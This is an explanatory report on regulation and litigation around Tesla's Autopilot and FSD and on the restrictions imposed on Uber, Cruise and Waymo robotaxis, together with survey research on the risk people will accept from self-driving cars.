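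The driver is legally responsible, but NHTSA's investigators are asking whether FSD sometimes makes a move so unexpectedly that the driver has no real chance to supervise it. Suppose a car waiting at a red light pulls away, accelerating at an ordinary 2 metres per second squared. After two seconds it has moved four metres, which may be far enough to put it in the path of crossing traffic. A driver who sees the mistake at once and brakes after a second and a half has reacted about as well as anyone could. If NHTSA finds that such cases are common, Tesla can no longer answer every complaint by saying the driver was responsible.

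Tesla did not immediately respond to the investigation but updated its software the same week, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency carried in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The update was almost certainly not a response to the investigation, because training and testing a new version takes far longer than a few days. Electrek notes that Tesla has since obtained several extensions of the deadline for handing over data on the violations.

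### When the cameras can't see

The most advanced investigation concerns how FSD behaves when glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view. Tesla's cars have a system to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the agency believes the system failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. NHTSA began the investigation in October 2024 with four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million cars.

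Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar can often detect a vehicle through fog or glare, so these crashes are directly relevant to the dispute about cameras and radar. Tesla says it has solved the glare problem by having the software read the raw light measurements from the camera sensor instead of a processed image. NHTSA doesn't know when Tesla sent out its update to the warning system or which cars have it.

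The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on it almost seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the warning system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla does not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it may have affected the other six.

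Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so the figure of nine crashes is better read as a minimum. A separate federal inquiry, opened in August 2025, is examining why Tesla filed some crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

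The engineering analysis could give NHTSA a basis for seeking a recall, and Tesla did not immediately comment on the escalation of the probe, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). If the analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will end around September 2027. Tesla could easily send drivers a better warning as a software download. If investigators conclude that the cameras are inadequate, the remedy could be far more expensive, because Tesla would have to change the cars' equipment or limit when FSD can operate.

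### The robotaxi cases

The Cybercab's missing controls complicate its certification, because many federal standards assume a human driver and refer to pedals or mirrors. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, as Zoox eventually did for its robotaxi, but exemptions limit how many vehicles it may put on the road. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA is now auditing how far that certification relied on Tesla's judgement that some standards don't apply. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and concerns the legal basis for selling them, not how well they drive.

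In the smallest case, a member of the public asked NHTSA on 23 September 2026 to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and attached three links to video footage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. Opening the file means only that NHTSA is reviewing the evidence. By law, the agency has 120 days to grant or deny the petition, so it has until late January 2027.

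Four reports without a crash would hardly have drawn attention if the drivers had been human, but these cars all run the same software.

| Subject of the case | Opened | Vehicles | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy for driver inattention | April 2024 | About 2 million | Inquiry into the 2023 recall |
| Poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
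| Traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation |
| Cybercab certification | September 2026 | About 1,000 | Audit opened |
| Speeding in school zones | October 2026 | About 1,000 | Petition under review |

### California and the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and can suspend a licence for misleading advertising. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of deceiving buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with claims that the cars could complete trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla answered that it had always told customers to supervise the system and the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

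An administrative judge heard the case in 2025, sided with the department, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's findings but dropped the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla time to correct its advertising before any suspension of sales.

Tesla had already renamed FSD. In early 2026 it avoided a halt to its sales in California by no longer using "Autopilot" to market its cars there, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It also stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada. After an order meant to stop Tesla from overselling its simpler system, buyers who want the car to keep its lane now have to subscribe to the more ambitious one, FSD.

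A private case over the same marketing continues in the federal courts. Law360's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair 'Self-Driving' Claims* (2026) reports that Tesla drivers asked an appeals court in April to let them keep suing as a group under California's unfair competition law.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

The case that has gone furthest in court began on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving his Model S after dark on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road a few miles from his home. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which overrode Autopilot's limit but left at least part of the system working. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

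The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee of them or brake. It crossed a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee admitted at once that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that stopping at signs was his job, but he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

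In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. On his last drive, it had already locked him out once, and he was one warning away from another lockout when he crashed. Tesla had recorded all of this but did not train him further or significantly restrict his use of the feature. Under the rules Tesla introduced with the December 2023 recall, a driver with this history would probably have lost Autosteer for a time.

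### What the jury had to decide

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Judge Bloom dismissed their claims that the car had a manufacturing fault and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, two claims went to trial: that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

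The plaintiffs identified three defects. Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, although the owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and other limited-access roads. Autopilot judged the driver's attention by the hands on the wheel and had no camera to watch the eyes. Its emergency braking reacted only to obstacles in the car's own lane. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's publicity had made these defects more dangerous by encouraging drivers to trust the car. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

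Tesla blamed the crash on McGee alone. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that no other car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The company said that its warnings were clear and that McGee had neither read nor followed them. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his decision to buy the car. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

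The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
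| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore punitive damages. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander, who had not accepted any warning and could not have taken control of the car. That may have influenced the jurors, but the facts of the two trials differ too much to show whether it did.

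### How strong was each side's case?

Tesla's argument about the technology of the time is strongest against the demand for better braking. The business lobby's appeal brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for harmless ones, and the car behind may then hit it. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, never firmly concluded that automatic braking should have activated.

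The argument is weaker on where Autopilot could operate. The car limited its speed to 45 miles an hour because it detected that it wasn't on a highway, so Tesla could have used the same information to keep Autosteer off. Tesla replied that the experts had never identified a comparable 2019 car with all the features they wanted. But General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. That year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, also recommended both kinds of safeguard to Tesla and five other carmakers, and Tesla did not respond.

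The plaintiffs' hardest problem was proving causation. Their experts conceded that switching Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped McGee from speeding up. He might have dropped his phone and crashed in any car. The plaintiffs argued that he reached for the phone because he trusted the car to cope. His 23 lockouts make that plausible, because they show that he regularly left Autopilot unsupervised, but they don't establish what he would have done that night without it.

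In June 2026 a Model 3 drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD. In either case, the finding supports Tesla and shows that a driver's claim that the software was on is not enough reason to blame it for a crash.

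### The fight over evidence

Both sides lost some credibility during the case. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that the court called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context. Tesla complained after the trial that the plaintiffs' lawyers had falsely presented the handling of the crash data as a cover-up, even though Bloom had earlier found no bad faith.

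Bloom's view later changed. In October 2025 she imposed sanctions on the company and called its violations "willful" and "deliberate". Tesla had denied to the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash existed, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The sanctions bear on how far outsiders can rely on Tesla's own account of a crash, not on whether Autopilot was defective. NHTSA depends heavily on such accounts in its investigations.

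### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief in Tesla's support on 9 July 2026. They want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they ask it to strike out the punitive damages, or at least cut them to three times the compensation Tesla owes. They argue that large punitive awards discourage innovation that benefits the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups filed their brief the same day and warned that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if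 adding each one exposes them to demands for more. In a third brief, announced in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for conduct that shows a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. In February 2025 a state appeals court applied this test to another death involving Autopilot, that of Jeremy Banner, and held that his estate had not shown the required level of negligence and could not seek punitive damages (Kuntz, 2025). Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases materially identical. Since a federal court has to apply Florida's law as Florida's courts would, this argument is probably Tesla's best chance of a large reduction in damages.

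If the punitive award falls to three times the compensation, Tesla will owe about $170 million in total. Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of the compensation, which would make the total about $85 million. Without punitive damages it would owe $42.6 million, less than the $60 million settlement it reportedly turned down before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The case was still pending in the latest version of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the appeal, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

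Florida's legislature may also change the rules for later cases. A bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Settling before trial

Since the verdict, Tesla has kept similar cases away from juries. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a February 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine blocking the road at the scene of an earlier accident. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. The terms of the settlement are confidential. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) and Chinese media covered it.

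The plaintiffs in that case had won an important ruling in May 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria let them pursue a claim that Tesla had fraudulently misrepresented what its cars could do. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), he found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading, so a jury could have heard years of Musk's promises as evidence. The same article mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian's death involving FSD, and puts the total claimed from Tesla in such cases at up to $14.5 billion. The amount claimed is a poor guide to what Tesla will pay.

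Settlements compensate families sooner and more reliably than appeals do, but they also keep evidence from the public. The 23 lockouts became widely known only because *Benavides* went to trial.

### Approval first in Europe and China

In the European Union, unlike in the United States, a manufacturer must obtain approval from a national authority before it sells a new type of car or driving system. FSD did not fit the existing rules for driver assistance, so Tesla applied under Article 39 of the approval regulation, which allows new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, five and a half years after the first American customers received it. Other member states can accept the Dutch approval individually, but a decision for the whole Union requires a vote of its members.

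European drivers had to wait for a product that may have made them safer. In return, they got a more mature version, and Tesla had to compile the comparison among its own cars that it had never given Americans.

China let Tesla release its system sooner, then tightened its rules. Tesla released driver assistance for city streets there in February 2025. The next month, three students died in a Xiaomi car that crashed shortly after its driver assistance had been in use. The government responded by telling carmakers to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and to get approval before sending updates to driver-assistance systems. By then, Tesla had given its product a Chinese name that means "intelligent assisted driving". In November 2025, Musk said Tesla had partial approval in China and hoped for full approval in early 2026.

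### What Tesla had to change and what it chose to

Regulators clearly forced Tesla to remove the rolling stop, strengthen Autopilot's warnings and stop using the Autopilot name in California. Tesla made each change only after an agency had intervened, and while disputing the agency's case. Tesla also offered a new name for FSD in Europe while German officials were objecting to the old one, though it is less clear that they forced this change.

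It is less clear whether regulation prompted the update for poor visibility. Tesla began work on it almost four months before NHTSA opened an investigation, so the investigation can't have been the cause. But Tesla began one day after it had to report a death to the agency. The duty to report may have influenced Tesla more in this case than the agency's power to order a recall, although the crash itself would have given any carmaker a reason to act.

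Tesla made most of the larger changes for its own reasons, and some of them made supervision stricter. In 2021, two years after the crash on Card Sound Road, it began using a camera inside the car to check whether drivers were watching the road. Other changes loosened supervision, as in 2024, when Tesla let many FSD drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as the camera could see their eyes. In December 2025, while NHTSA was investigating whether drivers had enough time to intervene, Musk said the newest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

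The open investigations haven't visibly slowed the robotaxi service either. Tesla extended unsupervised rides to Dallas and Houston the month after NHTSA upgraded the visibility case, and it took the Cybercab to Dallas two months after the audit began. An open investigation does not restrict what a company may sell or operate, and no other authority imposed such restrictions in Texas.

The *Benavides* verdict has most clearly affected how Tesla handles lawsuits. Any effect on the software is hard to trace, partly because Tesla had already revised much of the 2019 design before the trial. Tesla decided to drop Autopilot from new cars five months after the verdict but only weeks after California's order, which is the more likely reason.

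## Why were other self-driving companies stopped or restricted?

Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each lost permission to run self-driving cars on some or all of a state's roads, which has not happened to Tesla. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged one along a street in 2023, and Waymo's robotaxis kept driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026 without hitting anyone. In all three cases, the car made a mistake that an attentive person would probably have avoided. California was harshest with Cruise, which it believed had misled it. Differences in crash rates explain little about how the authorities responded.

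States imposed all three restrictions. They can control who tests or operates driverless cars on their roads, while NHTSA deals with defects. Autonomous Vehicle International points out that neither the Uber death nor the Cruise case led to a coherent national safety policy.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her at about 39 miles an hour. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to supervise.

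The NTSB, the federal crash investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to reduce false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

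That left Vasquez, who was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

Uber halted its road tests across North America the day after the crash and settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's testing in the state eight days after the crash. The NTSB later named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

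Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, at lower speeds and with two employees in each car, then sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, two years later. The crash had delayed its work and damaged its reputation, but no authority had ordered it to leave the business.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody inside to supervise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

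The first impact happened so quickly that a human driver might have hit her too. The dragging is much harder to excuse, because almost any driver who had just hit a pedestrian would have stayed where they were.

Cruise's staff met state, city and federal officials the next day, and what they disclosed is still partly in dispute. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the video, and that Cruise's staff had known about the dragging but had not mentioned it aloud. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the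 staff had set out to deceive the officials in those meetings.

Cruise left the dragging out of crash reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

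In 2024 Cruise resumed driving in a few cities, with employees at the wheel. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. The suspension surely made both problems worse by keeping Cruise's cars off the road while Waymo grew, but GM could have kept funding the business.

### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

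Waymo's trouble with school buses came to light in September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 miles an hour for a stopped bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, which tells traffic to wait while children cross. Waymo recalled the software in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, it had released that version from 20 August onwards and replaced it on 5 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 illegal passes that autumn, several of them after the update, and asked Waymo to keep its cars away while buses were loading, but Waymo declined. Federal investigators opened inquiries, but nobody took the cars off the road.

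In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. The child had minor injuries. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, NHTSA and the NTSB began investigations.

The next recall, in May, concerned floods. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross. Waymo had no permanent remedy ready. In the meantime, it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service, in effect keeping the cars away from floods they could not yet handle.

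### Into the construction zones

Waymo used the same kind of temporary remedy on freeways, where it had started carrying the public in November 2025. Its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. More incidents followed in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a rider there, wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2026) that he "genuinely thought we were about to die" when his car accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it.

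Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and in June recalled all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault is harder to repair, because a car that never enters a closed lane may be unable to avoid a hazard in an open one.

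Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to a copy of the recall record (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*), although a local news report (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) puts the return in late July.

Despite the repair, Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them to clear the road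 ahead. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder, and video showed an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

### The order of 11 November

On 11 November 2026, the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing. Waymo may not run driverless cars on any California freeway, but its service on ordinary streets continues. The department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. He told KQED that the cars had done this after the incidents of 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

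To return, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they encounter within their approved operating conditions. The DMV will review the evidence and can keep the restriction if it still finds deficiencies. It has set no date for a decision.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California has no power over freeways. The company told the Associated Press that it wanted to evaluate its performance, and that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 11 of them in 40 days and more than a dozen in the spring.

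Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed this second fault before filing the recalls, but still had no lasting remedy for the freeway fault at the end of the month.

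### How much does a clean record of near misses prove?

Waymo reports that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury, so California acted on the cars' behaviour before it had led to harm. Whether that was reasonable depends on how dangerous each incident was, which is hard to judge from only 11 incidents that caused no harm.

The calculation for Tesla's 380,000 clean miles works here too. If q is the chance that a car entering a closed lane hits someone or something, the highest value still consistent with 11 harmless incidents, at 95% confidence, is:

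q = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

A collision chance of nearly one in four per incident would therefore be compatible with what happened. The true figure is probably much lower, because the cars can still detect and avoid people inside a closed zone. But even at 2%, a fleet that kept entering closed lanes at the autumn rate of about 100 times a year would average two collisions a year on roads where people work on foot.

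Waymo could reply that the incidents were extremely rare. It gives over half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 rides, though only some of those rides used a freeway. Human drivers also enter work zones, and they kill people there every year. If the order leads passengers to ride with human drivers instead, it could cause some injuries.

The DMV still has the better argument, because Waymo had already told regulators that it had fixed this fault. The order is also narrow, since it doesn't affect the streets where Waymo has its strong safety record. That record doesn't cover freeways.

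### Comparing the three restrictions

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Death | Severe injury | None reported |
| People at risk | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Road workers and police |
| Restriction | All testing in Arizona | All driverless driving in California | Driverless driving on California freeways |
| Time from incident to restriction | 8 days | 22 days | 6 days after the Route 101 closure |
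| Later course | Resumed elsewhere, then sold | Resumed with drivers, then closed | City service continues |

Crash rates don't reliably predict which companies a state will restrict. Waymo lost its freeway service in a year when its cars had about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Cruise had also published a favourable comparison of its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hailing in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) questions how such comparisons calculated the human crash rate and suggests that it may have been too high. Regulators could hardly rank companies by crash rate, because Waymo is the only one that shares its mileage voluntarily, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). A good record may still have helped Waymo keep its city service.

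An explanation based on the kind of error fits all three cases better. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who criticised Tesla's safety data, argues that people judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. Most drivers believe they would have seen Herzberg, stayed put after hitting someone, and obeyed the highway patrol. But they would also have waited for a school bus, and no state suspended Waymo when its cars failed to. Texas did not yet require a state permit for driverless cars in 2025, so it had no permit to suspend. An obvious error may be necessary for a restriction, but an authority also needs the power to impose one.

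Repetition mattered most in the Waymo case, where the DMV cited it explicitly. Arizona suspended Uber after a single death. The Cruise case falls in between. The DMV had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, but the full suspension followed one event. When there are no injuries, a regulator needs other good evidence of danger, such as a fault that returns after a repair.

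Cruise's lack of candour probably explains some of the severity of its suspension. The DMV let Cruise's cars keep running for three weeks after the crash, then suspended them 11 days after receiving the full video. But the video revealed both a dangerous driving error and an omission by Cruise, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Arizona suspended Uber without accusing it of hiding anything, so candour offers little protection after a death.

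All three companies endangered people who had not chosen to ride in their cars. Officials may well be stricter when that happens, but we can't tell from these cases, because none involved danger only to passengers.

Local hostility explains less of these decisions than it might seem to. Ducey welcomed Uber to Arizona after a dispute over permits in California. San Francisco officials opposed both Cruise's and Waymo's expansion in 2023, yet the DMV suspended only Cruise. According to CBS News, the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, less than a year before it barred the company from freeways. Publicity is harder to rule out, because the video from Interstate 280 spread widely in the days before the order became public.

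Three cases are too few to separate six explanations, especially when two of them involve the same department. All three also ended in a restriction, and a proper test would compare them with the many incidents that did not, such as Waymo's incidents on flooded roads. The rules also changed between the cases. California adopted new ones in 2026 that the California DMV says give it broader reporting and enforcement tools, so a narrow restriction on Waymo may partly reflect better tools rather than greater tolerance. The cases also show only what officials did, which can differ from what the public would have accepted.

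### Failures without a crash

Two months before the California order, Naomi Yarin and Preet Anand argued in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that the industry was measuring too little. Both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They accept that robotaxis crash less, but distinguish road safety, which concerns how the car moves, from "community safety", which concerns the passengers and everyone the car passes.

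Some examples involve cars that obstruct emergency services. One Waymo held up an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer climbed in and moved the car. Other examples involve passengers who can't look after themselves. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called the emergency services about 99 times for people who had passed out or could not get out. Passengers can also get stuck when the car responds to a threat outside by stopping and contacting support. The last concern is that a street with fewer drivers has fewer people to notice a crime or help someone in trouble.

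They trace all of this to the missing driver, who was a possible danger to passengers but also a safeguard. This explanation is a useful correction to crash statistics, and it fits the traffic break on Interstate 280 well, since the car failed to cooperate with people managing a hazard. It fits the closed lanes less well, since they are an ordinary road safety failure that a crash rate misses only because nobody was hit.

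The evidence for the wider argument is still thin. Yarin and Anand, who both now work for companies that sell safety-related services, mostly collect incidents from the news and don't compare them with how often taxi drivers block ambulances or ignore a passenger in distress. They propose defining these harms precisely enough to count them, which would help with that comparison. NHTSA has already treated one of these harms as serious. In July 2026 it wrote to the industry telling companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency responders.

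## How safe do people say a self-driving car must be, and how do they act?

In surveys, people want self-driving cars to be several times safer than human drivers, and about seven in ten Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Yet Waymo gives over half a million rides a week. Surveys measure stated tolerance, the risk people say they would accept, while ridership is evidence of revealed tolerance, the risk they accept in practice. The two also differ for ordinary driving, since many people who use the roads every day tell researchers the present risk is unacceptable.

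### How many deaths would people accept?

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent measured how much risk people said they would accept from human-driven or self-driving cars, without asking anyone to compare the two. Interviewers in South Korea and China approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and the researchers analysed 1,048 responses. They randomly assigned each participant to think about either human-driven cars or a future in which self-driving cars did the everyday driving. Both groups rated the same list of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

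The list covered property damage, injury and death, with eight frequencies for each. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. Fewer people accepted a risk as it became more frequent, and the results lay close to a straight line when the researchers put frequency on a logarithmic scale:

A = a − b × log₁₀ f

Here A is the share of people who accept the risk, f is how often it happens per person per year, and a and b describe the line for one group. Rearranging the formula gives the frequency that any chosen share of people would accept:

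f = 10^((a − A)/b)

Liu and colleagues calculated f for both groups at six levels of acceptance, from 30% to 80%, and divided the value for human drivers by the value for self-driving cars. For example, half of the South Korean participants would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers but only 0.22 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5.

Averaged over the six levels, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both. People were strictest about deaths, as one would expect. But the Chinese participants were stricter about property damage than about injuries, which is a reason to treat the ratios as rough.

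Participants also rejected the present risk of human driving:

| Road deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Half would accept from human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Actual figure at the time | 8.5 | 18.8 |

The actual risk from human drivers was about eight times what half of the South Koreans would accept, and about 90 times what half of the Chinese would. Liu and colleagues cite American studies in which people wanted the risk of motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower. Yet hardly anyone in these countries stays off the roads because of the risk. People need to get to work, so they put up with a risk that they reject on a questionnaire, and they may do the same with self-driving cars.

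The table also shows that "four to five times as safe" is easy to misread, because the ratio compares self-driving cars with the risk people would accept from human drivers, which is far below the risk human drivers actually pose. Compared with actual road deaths, half of the participants wanted self-driving cars to be about 38 times safer in South Korea and 376 times safer in China.

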